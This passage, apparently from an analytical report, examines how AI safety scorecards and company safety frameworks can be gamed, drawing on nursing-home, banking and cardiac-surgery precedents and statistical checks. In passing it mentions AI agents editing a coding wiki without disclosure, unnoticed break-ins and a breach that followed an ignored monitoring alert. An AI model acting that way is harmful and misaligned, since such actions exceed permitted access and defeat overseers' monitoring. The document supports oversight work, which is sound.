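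Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own survey and the superintelligence statement, for which it gathered signatures. The survey at least produces information. Endorsing the statement shows that a company agrees with the institute, which may be a good sign if the institute is right, but it is weak evidence of how well the company finds and corrects mistakes.

### Taking companies at their word

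The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. For example, it cites Anthropic's own survey answer as evidence that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice. The institute also left out some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about them.

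American nursing homes show what can happen when a scorecard relies on data from the organisations it grades. Since December 2008, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, has given each home one to five stars. Inspectors' findings set the starting rating. A home could then gain one star for high staffing and another for good results on measures such as the share of residents with pressure sores. The homes supplied the data for both extra stars, so a home that inspectors rated average could reach five stars on its own figures.

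Medicare's star ratings for nursing homes rose quickly. Katie Thomas reported in *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (2014) that 37 percent of homes had four or five stars in 2009 and nearly half had them by 2013. Some homes may have hired more nurses to earn their stars, but no one could tell from the ratings alone how many had.

In April 2018 the agency began using the homes' payroll records instead of their own statements about staffing. Jordan Rau compared the two sources for Kaiser Health News in *'Like a Ghost Town'* (2018). Of more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing according to the payroll records, and the average fall was 12 percent. That July the agency gave the lowest staffing rating to almost 1,400 homes, about one in eleven, because they had too few registered nurses or could not show that they had enough.

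The homes had not necessarily lied. Under the old system they reported their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and some may really have had more nurses on duty then. The payroll system also had stricter rules about which hours counted. But payroll records are harder to inflate, because a home needs them to pay its staff and adding an imaginary nurse would leave a paper trail. An AI scorecard could use similar records. A contract and a dated invoice from an outside testing company would be better evidence than a "yes" on a survey, and might also show how many days the testers had.

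### Grading on a known date

Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski used the payroll data to study daily staffing in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019). They found that homes had more staff around the time of their yearly inspection and fewer afterwards. Inspectors are not supposed to announce their visits, but homes can guess roughly when the next one is due.

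Large banks know how they will be scored. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, scores each big bank on how much damage its failure would do to the financial system. The score is based on the bank's share of the total for the world's largest banks on measures such as size, complexity and dealings with other banks. A higher score can put the bank in a higher bracket, where it must fund itself with more of its shareholders' money. Regulators have traditionally taken the figures from the balance sheet on the last day of the year.

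Suppose a bank normally scores 236, in a bracket that begins at 230. If it shrinks the business being scored by 3 percent for the last few days of December, it scores 229 and falls into the bracket below. This reduces its required capital by half a percentage point of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, adjusted for how risky they are). If it has $1 trillion of these, it needs $5 billion less capital, and it can grow back in January.

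Markus Behn and colleagues examined banks' quarterly figures in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019) and found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end. Banks cut more when they had more to gain from a lower score, and when they could adjust their balance sheets more easily. Some cuts were big enough to reduce the supply of certain financial services to everyone else, so the scoring caused a small disturbance each year in the system regulators were trying to protect. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the whole year instead of figures from a single date.

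AI developers also know roughly when they will be graded. The institute publishes the index about twice a year, and in 2026 companies received its survey six weeks before the cutoff for evidence. A developer could publish a policy in May and release a poorly documented model in late June. It would be hard to withdraw the policy unnoticed, since anyone may have kept a copy, but the model would not be graded for about six months.

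There is no sign that developers have timed releases this way, and competition with each other probably affects their timing far more. Even so, the cut-off means that grades can miss recent developments. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* used evidence up to 8 November. By the time it came out, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released new models that the reviewers had not considered. The July 2025 edition had similar gaps. In *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, the institute noted that the scoring missed xAI's release of Grok 4, which might have lowered a grade, and OpenAI's promise to sign the EU code, which might have raised one.

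The 2026 cut-off had a more serious effect. By 3 June, at least two of Anthropic's break-ins had happened without the company noticing, and OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' edits to the German coding wiki. The index has an indicator for major safety incidents, but the reviewers could not have counted any of these. A later cut-off would have helped only a little, because the grade could include only incidents that developers had found and told someone about.

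### Tests that developers can prepare for

Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are collections of publicly available safety benchmarks. One of them, AIR-Bench, consists of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, and the score is the share it refuses. Because anyone can read the requests, a developer could train its model on very similar ones and gain a high score without fixing the underlying problem.

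The Future of Life Institute encourages companies to raise these scores. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) web page lists ways for each company to improve its grade "with relatively modest effort", and the advice to Mistral includes "Improve weak safety benchmark performance". Mistral could do that by making its models safer or by training them specifically to score well on the benchmarks. The page also recommends some much harder changes, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its safety advisers.

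The index doesn't show whether any developer has trained towards the tests, but the results are a reason for caution. The table shows the average scores for five companies' models.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
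| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, and Z.ai's came first on AIR-Bench, also from Stanford. Both were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the third set, which includes tests of lying under pressure and resistance to attacks on AI agents. Developers could produce this pattern by training towards the two Stanford sets. Honest developers could also produce it if their models refuse dangerous requests well but have other weaknesses, because the three sets measure different things. Mistral's model did worst on all three, so the benchmarks do seem to detect a weak model.

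A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. HELM Safety partly corrects for this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program. Z.ai's model scored only 0.46 on XSTest. The model may refuse too readily, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also did poorly on some tests where refusing was the right answer.

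Some of the numbers may be wrong. Google's model has an accuracy of 0.00 on a HELM Safety test of social bias, which looks more like a technical failure than a real result. Its published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests. None of the benchmarks had a result for Meta's flagship model, so reviewers had to grade Meta in this domain without them.

Reviewers described a pass on the benchmarks as little more than "basic functionality", and the institute tells readers to treat the scores as a floor. xAI's model scored 0.87 on HELM Safety, the same as Google's, but xAI received an F for Current Harms. Reviewers had considered reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

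### Surgeons who chose their patients

A developer can also look better if the grader sees mainly its easier or better-prepared cases. The best-studied example comes from heart surgery.

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. The state added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar report cards that November. The results looked excellent at first. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992, a drop of 41 percent.

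Risk adjustment is meant to be fair to surgeons with very sick patients. The state estimates how many deaths to expect from the conditions that hospitals record, and compares that figure with actual deaths:

adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

If a hospital has 3 deaths when the state expects 3, its ratio is 1. If it then records more of its patients' existing illnesses and the state expects 4, the ratio falls to 0.75, although just as many people have died. New York hospitals did start to record more illness. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease more than doubled in two years. Better record-keeping, sicker patients and exaggeration could each account for some of that increase. The unadjusted death rate, which doesn't depend on recorded illness, fell by only 21 percent,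 from 3.52 to 2.78 deaths per 100 patients.

Surgeons could also improve their figures by operating on healthier people. Doctors usually know things about a patient that the state's formula can't include, so they can tell which of two patients with the same recorded risk is more likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

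A study limited to patients who had the operation can't detect harm to patients surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues therefore studied everyone covered by Medicare who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. Many of these patients need a bypass, but hospitals can't easily select who is in the group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years.

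The two groups of patients led to opposite conclusions. Among those who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point more in the report-card states than elsewhere, much as earlier studies had found. Among all heart-attack patients, deaths rose by 0.45 points on a base of 33 percent, though the evidence was weak. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

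The published death rate improved, but patients who had been in hospital the year before, and so were probably sicker, did clearly worse. Their rate of returning with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of about 9.4 percent among all patients. They also had more repeat heart attacks, and hospitals spent more on their care.

The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating complicated cases, took in more of the sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years, and that weak surgeons might later stop operating and others might improve. They also suggest grading hospitals on everyone who arrives with a heart attack rather than on the patients surgeons choose to operate on.

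The AI Safety Index has a similar weakness because it concentrates on flagship models that companies have released. A developer could test and document its flagship carefully while doing much less for its other models. The false tip in Philadelphia came from a small model, and the main model behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. The institute says it focuses on released models because companies disclose too little about internal ones. That is understandable, but a company could move its riskiest work to models the graders don't examine and keep the same grade. As suggested for hospitals, graders could ask about every model a developer runs, including those only its own staff use.

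### What scorecards have changed

The Future of Life Institute says in the summary of the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that it brings reviewers together "to improve incentives" for companies that might otherwise put profit before safety. It does not claim to be a neutral observer, so it is fair to ask whether companies have done anything in response.

Developers have at least become more willing to answer survey questions. For the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) lists responses from OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), and none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded for December 2025, which brought the total to five. The total was still five in July 2026, when Meta responded but xAI did not.

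The institute's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), says that five leading companies took part in the survey "for the first time". Three of them had already answered in July. December was the first time that as many as five had taken part, but many readers would think that all five were new.

In an interview for *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that companies were taking the index more seriously. He cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as one improvement. Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that it would soon publish a whistleblowing policy. By the summer of 2026 it had released one on violations of its safety framework, but its broader policy remained internal. Over the same period, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety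 frameworks.

Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and companies had other reasons to make these changes. California's law and the EU's code both call for safety frameworks, and the institute links the newer versions to approaching legal deadlines. No group of similar companies went ungraded, so nobody can compare graded and ungraded companies the way economists compared England and Scotland. The whistleblowing changes are the most plausible effect of the index, because the institute asked detailed questions about whistleblowing and two previously silent companies then answered them.

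A developer that is open with one grader may not be open with another. In December 2025 Anthropic answered the institute's survey but did not submit a report for Stanford's transparency index, while Meta did the opposite, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A developer may not respond partly because it thinks its customers don't read that scorecard, or because its staff had too little time that month.

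An indicator that is easy to satisfy can still be useful if it gets a company to put something specific in writing. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of "broad internal use", which helped reviewers see that staff were already relying on the model before anyone outside the company had assessed it. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use. Journalists and former employees can also compare written policies with what later happens. Meta has a whistleblowing policy, but it also obtained a ruling under which a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks an agreement not to disparage the company. Reviewers had both facts when they gave Meta a D+ for governance.

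## Commitments written for graders

A written policy helps outsiders judge a company only if they can tell when the company breaks it. Many promises in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, are too loose for that. A grader can truthfully record that a company has a rule for dangerous models, even if the rule leaves the company free to do what it would have done anyway. The looseness isn't necessarily deliberate, since an honest company that can't predict what its next model will do also has reason to avoid firm promises.

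### How a promise can bind nobody

Some promises have no fixed threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025) requires a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI decides case by case how well the safeguards must work. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

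Other promises apply only past a threshold, and the company judges whether it has crossed it. The strictest duties in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as one "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". Roughly, that means AI could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July, explaining that it had proven difficult to define. Fixed tests do go out of date quickly, but relying on judgment lets the company that would have to stop work decide whether its model has crossed the threshold.

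A promise can also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it delays "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and it delays until it can do the same. Neither situation holds if even one careless competitor is close behind.

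OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the idea drew criticism when the framework came out. OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders would at least know that the promise had changed. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

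Leaders can often overrule the people who apply the framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" (April 2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. A grader may wrongly assume that an advisory group can stop releases, although an override is not a defect in itself, since somebody has to make the final decision.

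Companies can also rewrite the promise. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches the top level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also writes that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level", so it may replace the promise before anyone learns whether it would have kept it. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, but it can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as one in April that let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

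The loosest commitments are promises to consider something. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases its other commitments don't cover (July 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

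Escape clauses that each look mild can together make a promise unlikely to work. Suppose a company develops a dangerous model, and there is a 50 percent chance that the company declares the threshold crossed, a 40 percent chance that the condition about rivals holds, an 80 percent chance that leaders accept the advice and a 70 percent chance that the text has not changed by then. If these chances are independent, the promise has about an 11 percent chance of stopping anything.

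### A five-part test

Readers of a commitment can ask who must do what, by when, on what trigger, who checks, and what happens if the commitment is broken. The table applies these questions to two current statements about stopping a model. The first comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes monitoring the company set up after the Hugging Face breach.

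| Question | OpenAI's 30-minute rule (18 August 2026) | Anthropic's pledge to consider pausing (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do what? | The safety, security and research teams must pause the flagged activity | Anthropic, with no person or team named, must "strongly consider" a pause |
| By when? | Within 30 minutes, unless they have shown that the alert is false | No deadline |
| On what trigger? | Automated monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary | None |
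| Who checks? | OpenAI names nobody | Nobody is named for this pledge |
| What follows a breach? | OpenAI states no consequence | Anthropic states no consequence, and a breach would be almost impossible to show |

The 30-minute rule gives clear answers to the first three questions. Its best feature is that staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the activity. If the system had given June's alert the highest priority, the rule would have required the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue before the Hugging Face breach to establish conclusively that the alert was false.

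Even this rule has weaknesses. OpenAI writes that the teams "are expected to" pause the activity and that this is its "current implementation", so the company could drop the rule without amending its framework. It could also reduce pauses by making the monitor less sensitive. A complete version of the rule might have an outside auditor read the alert log every quarter and publish the number of alerts that staff had neither cleared nor acted on in time. After each such failure, the affected system could stay off until the auditor agreed to a restart.

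Anthropic's pledge would be hard to repair in this way, because considering a pause leaves no trace that an auditor could check. Its promises about documents are much easier to check. For example, it must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could pass it with a report that was on time but wrongly concluded a dangerous model was safe. The reports are still useful, since they give outside experts reasoning to criticise.

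A grader also has to check which document contains a promise, because the consequences of breaking it depend on the document. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of laws such as California's. When it published that framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older, separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law differs from its policy. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary framework may face bad press but no legal penalty.

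### What happened to the promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. The companies' documents clearly support this for Anthropic, but the evidence for OpenAI is more mixed.

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, replaced it with the delays that depend on rivals and a list of safety measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry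 but "cannot commit to following" alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. The argument is reasonable for a company whose competitors are reckless. But several leading developers could each make it about the others, and then none would pause even if all would prefer to.

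In the new version, Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct and made more promises about disclosure. It must now publish the regular risk reports and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

OpenAI's April 2025 framework still contains the instruction to halt at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also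 moved resources towards safety. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security.

Whether that kept the promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached the Critical level. For a model that it merely expects to reach that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development. The halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could do by writing a standard. A stricter reading might be that a company that can't rule out the most dangerous level should stop all work on the model.

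The framework may not have caused the pause. The pause lasted two full weeks, so if it was over by 18 August, it began before the finding about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI also gives the Hugging Face breach as a reason for slowing down. Still, OpenAI stopped expensive work that the framework did not clearly require it to stop, so a grader who read only the framework would have underestimated what the company did.

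The institute's summary reports Google DeepMind's and Meta's retreat without quoting the passages that changed, so readers have less to check. The institute also looked at statements from the first half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of them specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so these statements fail most of the five-part test.

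### Studies that compared promises with conduct

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

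The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero and an average of 17 percent. (The study also prints 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no perfect score on three indicators, the average can't exceed 21.)

A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Wang and colleagues did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken its promise or had kept it without documenting it publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some points were much easier to earn than others.

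| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | Membership of a US government consortium | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with government | An agreement giving a government institute access to models | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with adequate resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Mark AI-made audio and images (four indicators) | Suitable tools and standards, or making no such models | 14 of 16 on all four |

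Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got all four points in the last row. Suppose one of them met 11 of the 30 indicators, or 37 percent. If those four were excluded, it would have met 7 of 26, or 27 percent.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did this to apply one minimum standard to a vague promise, which is defensible, and they doubt whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

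The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The members may have kept more of their promises, but most are also large firms that publish a lot, which could raise their scores. The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, because every company published information about its models' capabilities and would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. According to Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* took a different approach in 2024 by asking the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting.

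The Future of Life Institute counts a company as complying with the 2024 Seoul commitments if it has published a safety framework. Z.ai and Mistral failed this check. A framework would pass even if it set no fixed thresholds, let leadership override it and let the company amend it at will, so a grader needs the five-part test to find out what the framework obliges the company to do.

### Does grading reward promises that companies later withdraw?

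On one reading of the weakened pledges, a company gets credit for an ambitious promise while it is easy to keep, then withdraws it when it becomes hard to keep. The AI Safety Index offers some support for this. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause, and it still had the best grade for safety frameworks, even though the Index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and asked it to reverse the change. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the dropped pledge, so the unchanged grade doesn't prove that withdrawing a promise goes unpenalized.

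On the other reading, people noticed the retreat only because the promise was public. A company that privately planned to pause, and then privately changed its mind, would have faced no such scrutiny or criticism. Anthropic made the comparison easy by keeping its old versions online and publishing a log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders also keep records. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded in August that OpenAI's safety page had replaced its link to the April 2025 framework with newer material. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

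Both readings can be true, but the second seems better supported, because the criticism is on record while the link between grades and ambitious wording is a guess. However, the criticism falls only on companies that promised something. If a tracker reports broken promises, a company that makes ten and breaks two has a breach rate of 20 percent, while one that makes none has no breaches. Counting kept promises instead would favour a company that made 30 trivial ones. Mowshowitz describes a related worry that if Anthropic can't make the commitment, other companies may ask why they should.

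Developers are most easily caught breaking promises that are precise. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the delay had produced better tests and that rushing would produce worse ones. That may well be right. But the lapse was visible only because the deadline was exact, and a promise to test "regularly" would have left no lapse to report. One of the lessons Anthropic drew was that its policy needed more flexibility.

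The AI Safety Index partly avoids this problem by grading companies against an absolute standard instead of their own promises, so Mistral gained nothing from having no framework to weaken. Anyone tracking broken promises could similarly ask every company the same question, such as whether it has ever stopped training a model because of a safety finding, and record "no commitment" as a result instead of leaving a blank.

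## How to tell whether a better number means better practice

When a developer's incident count falls by half, or its average repair time drops from 40 days to 20, the developer may have become better at correcting mistakes, or it may only have found ways to improve the number. Six checks can help a reader tell which. The easiest requires little more than an old copy of the rules, and the hardest requires access to the developer's models. No single check proves gaming, because every warning sign also has innocent causes.

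### Changes in the definition, search or reporting rule

An incident count depends on how often things go wrong and on how the developer detects, classifies and reports incidents, so it can change even when things go wrong as often as before. To interpret a change, a reader needs dated copies of the incident definition and the reporting rule, and some measure of how much effort went into looking for incidents.

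Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents one year and 40 the next, but reviewed 10 million transcripts in the first year and 4 million in the second. The rate rose from 6 to 10 incidents per million transcripts, so its agents may have got worse even though the count fell. The rates are comparable only if the developer picked transcripts in the same way both times. Even then, if it always starts with the most suspicious transcripts, a smaller review will have a higher rate when the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

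In the first quarter of 2012, JP Morgan changed how one of its offices calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose on a bad day. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank disclosed the change in May, on a conference call about a $2 billion trading loss in that office. A bank can lower its value at risk without taking less risk, for instance by using a different span of past prices, or by estimating the loss it would expect to exceed on 5 days in 100 instead of 1 day in 100.

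An average can also improve because the mix of cases has changed. Schoen (2022) reported that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2019, and 52 days for those from 2021. Schoen warned that a change in what the team chose to study could shift the figures as much as a change in vendors' behaviour. As a rough test using the published numbers, holding each vendor's share of the flaws at its 2019 level gives a 2021 average of 53 days, so the balance between the main vendors hardly mattered. But about two-thirds of the fall came from dozens of vendors grouped as "others", whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Project Zero may have been looking at different companies within that group. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux, again at their 2019 shares, the average fell only from 68 days to 62.

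Public databases need the same scrutiny. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, which they estimated covered 2 cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other six, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Publishing a candid figure can therefore raise a count far more than any change in a company's chatbot would.

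A change in the counting rule rarely explains the whole change in a number. The FAA attributed the 2010 rise in controllers' errors mostly to better reporting, but auditors concluded that part of the rise came from an actual increase in errors. The best evidence is a count of the same year's events under both the old rule and the new one, which only those who hold the records can supply.

### Bunching at a deadline

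When a deadline changes behaviour, cases usually cluster just before it. Suppose a developer promises to repair flaws within 30 days of a report. Its usual pattern suggests about 4 repairs on each day around the limit, but its records show 19 on day 30 and 1 on each of the next five days.

day 30: 19 − 4 = 15 too many

days 31 to 35: 5 × (4 − 1) = 15 too few

The two figures match, which suggests that staff finished 15 repairs on day 30 that they would otherwise have finished on days 31 to 35. Chance is unlikely to explain the extra repairs, since a day with 4 expected repairs would rarely have more than 8. If only 5 repairs had been missing after day 30, the other 10 must have come from elsewhere. They might be repairs of flaws that would otherwise have stayed open much longer, or repairs that staff could have finished earlier but left until the last day.

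The expected 4 repairs a day is an estimate. Analysts fit a smooth curve to the days well away from the deadline and extend it across the days they left out, so the result depends on how many days they leave out and which curve they choose. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews this method, which economists first developed to study how people respond to tax thresholds. The method needs many cases, because small counts can easily double by chance. On a tracker with a tenth as many flaws, the expected count would be 0.4 repairs a day, and chance alone would produce two or more on day 30 about 6 percent of the time.

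A peak in repairs at the day-30 deadline does not show how staff created it. They may have worked faster, blocked only the reported example, or written "day 30" beside a repair they made on day 33. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), English emergency departments were 2.5 times as likely to finish a visit in the ten minutes before the four-hour limit as in any other ten minutes, yet the target seems to have saved lives. A tester could compare repairs from day 30 with repairs from, say, days 10 to 20. If a much larger share of the day-30 repairs fail, staff probably sacrificed quality to meet the deadline.

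Release schedules are a common innocent cause of late repairs. Project Zero gives a vendor 14 extra days after the 90-day deadline if a fix is on its way, and Microsoft used them for 15 of the 80 flaws it repaired. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly updates are the reason. But a monthly schedule by itself should not produce a peak in repairs at one age. If reports arrive evenly through the month, a single update will repair some flaws at 20 days old and others at 45. A peak at day 30 is therefore more suspicious when the reports came in on many dates than when they came in one batch.

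A smooth curve doesn't prove honesty either, because a developer that backdates its late repairs to a range of earlier days will leave no peak.

### Two lists and their overlap

Incidents missing from a company's list may turn up on somebody else's. Suppose a company lists 20 incidents, outside researchers list 15, and 5 incidents are on both lists. The researchers found 5 of the company's 20, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the incidents, then their 15 are a quarter of the total:

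estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists together contain 30 different incidents (20 + 15 − 5), so the other 30, half of the total, are on neither.

Statisticians call this capture-recapture. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applied it to two registers of work injuries. One listed 70,063 injuries and the other 44,075, with 31,189 appearing in both. The simple formula gives an estimate of about 16,100 more injuries that neither register recorded. The study estimated 13,522 after adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth.

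The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false. Incidents dramatic enough for a company to notice are also the ones journalists hear about, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. With 10 shared incidents instead of 5, the formula would give a total of 30, with only 5 on neither list. But if researchers deliberately look where the company does not, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. With 2 shared incidents, the total would be 150. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes both errors, and suggests that if the police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably knows the cause too.

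An analyst can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, but even with three, the analyst has to assume something about how all three relate.

Analysts must also recognise when different lists include the same incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) counted 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, and warns that some incidents appear in more than one. Missed matches reduce the overlap and raise the estimated total. All three databases depend on published reports, which lowers the estimate, but the two errors may not cancel out.

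The company's own list is usually harder to get. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the same three databases and studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents in those filings.

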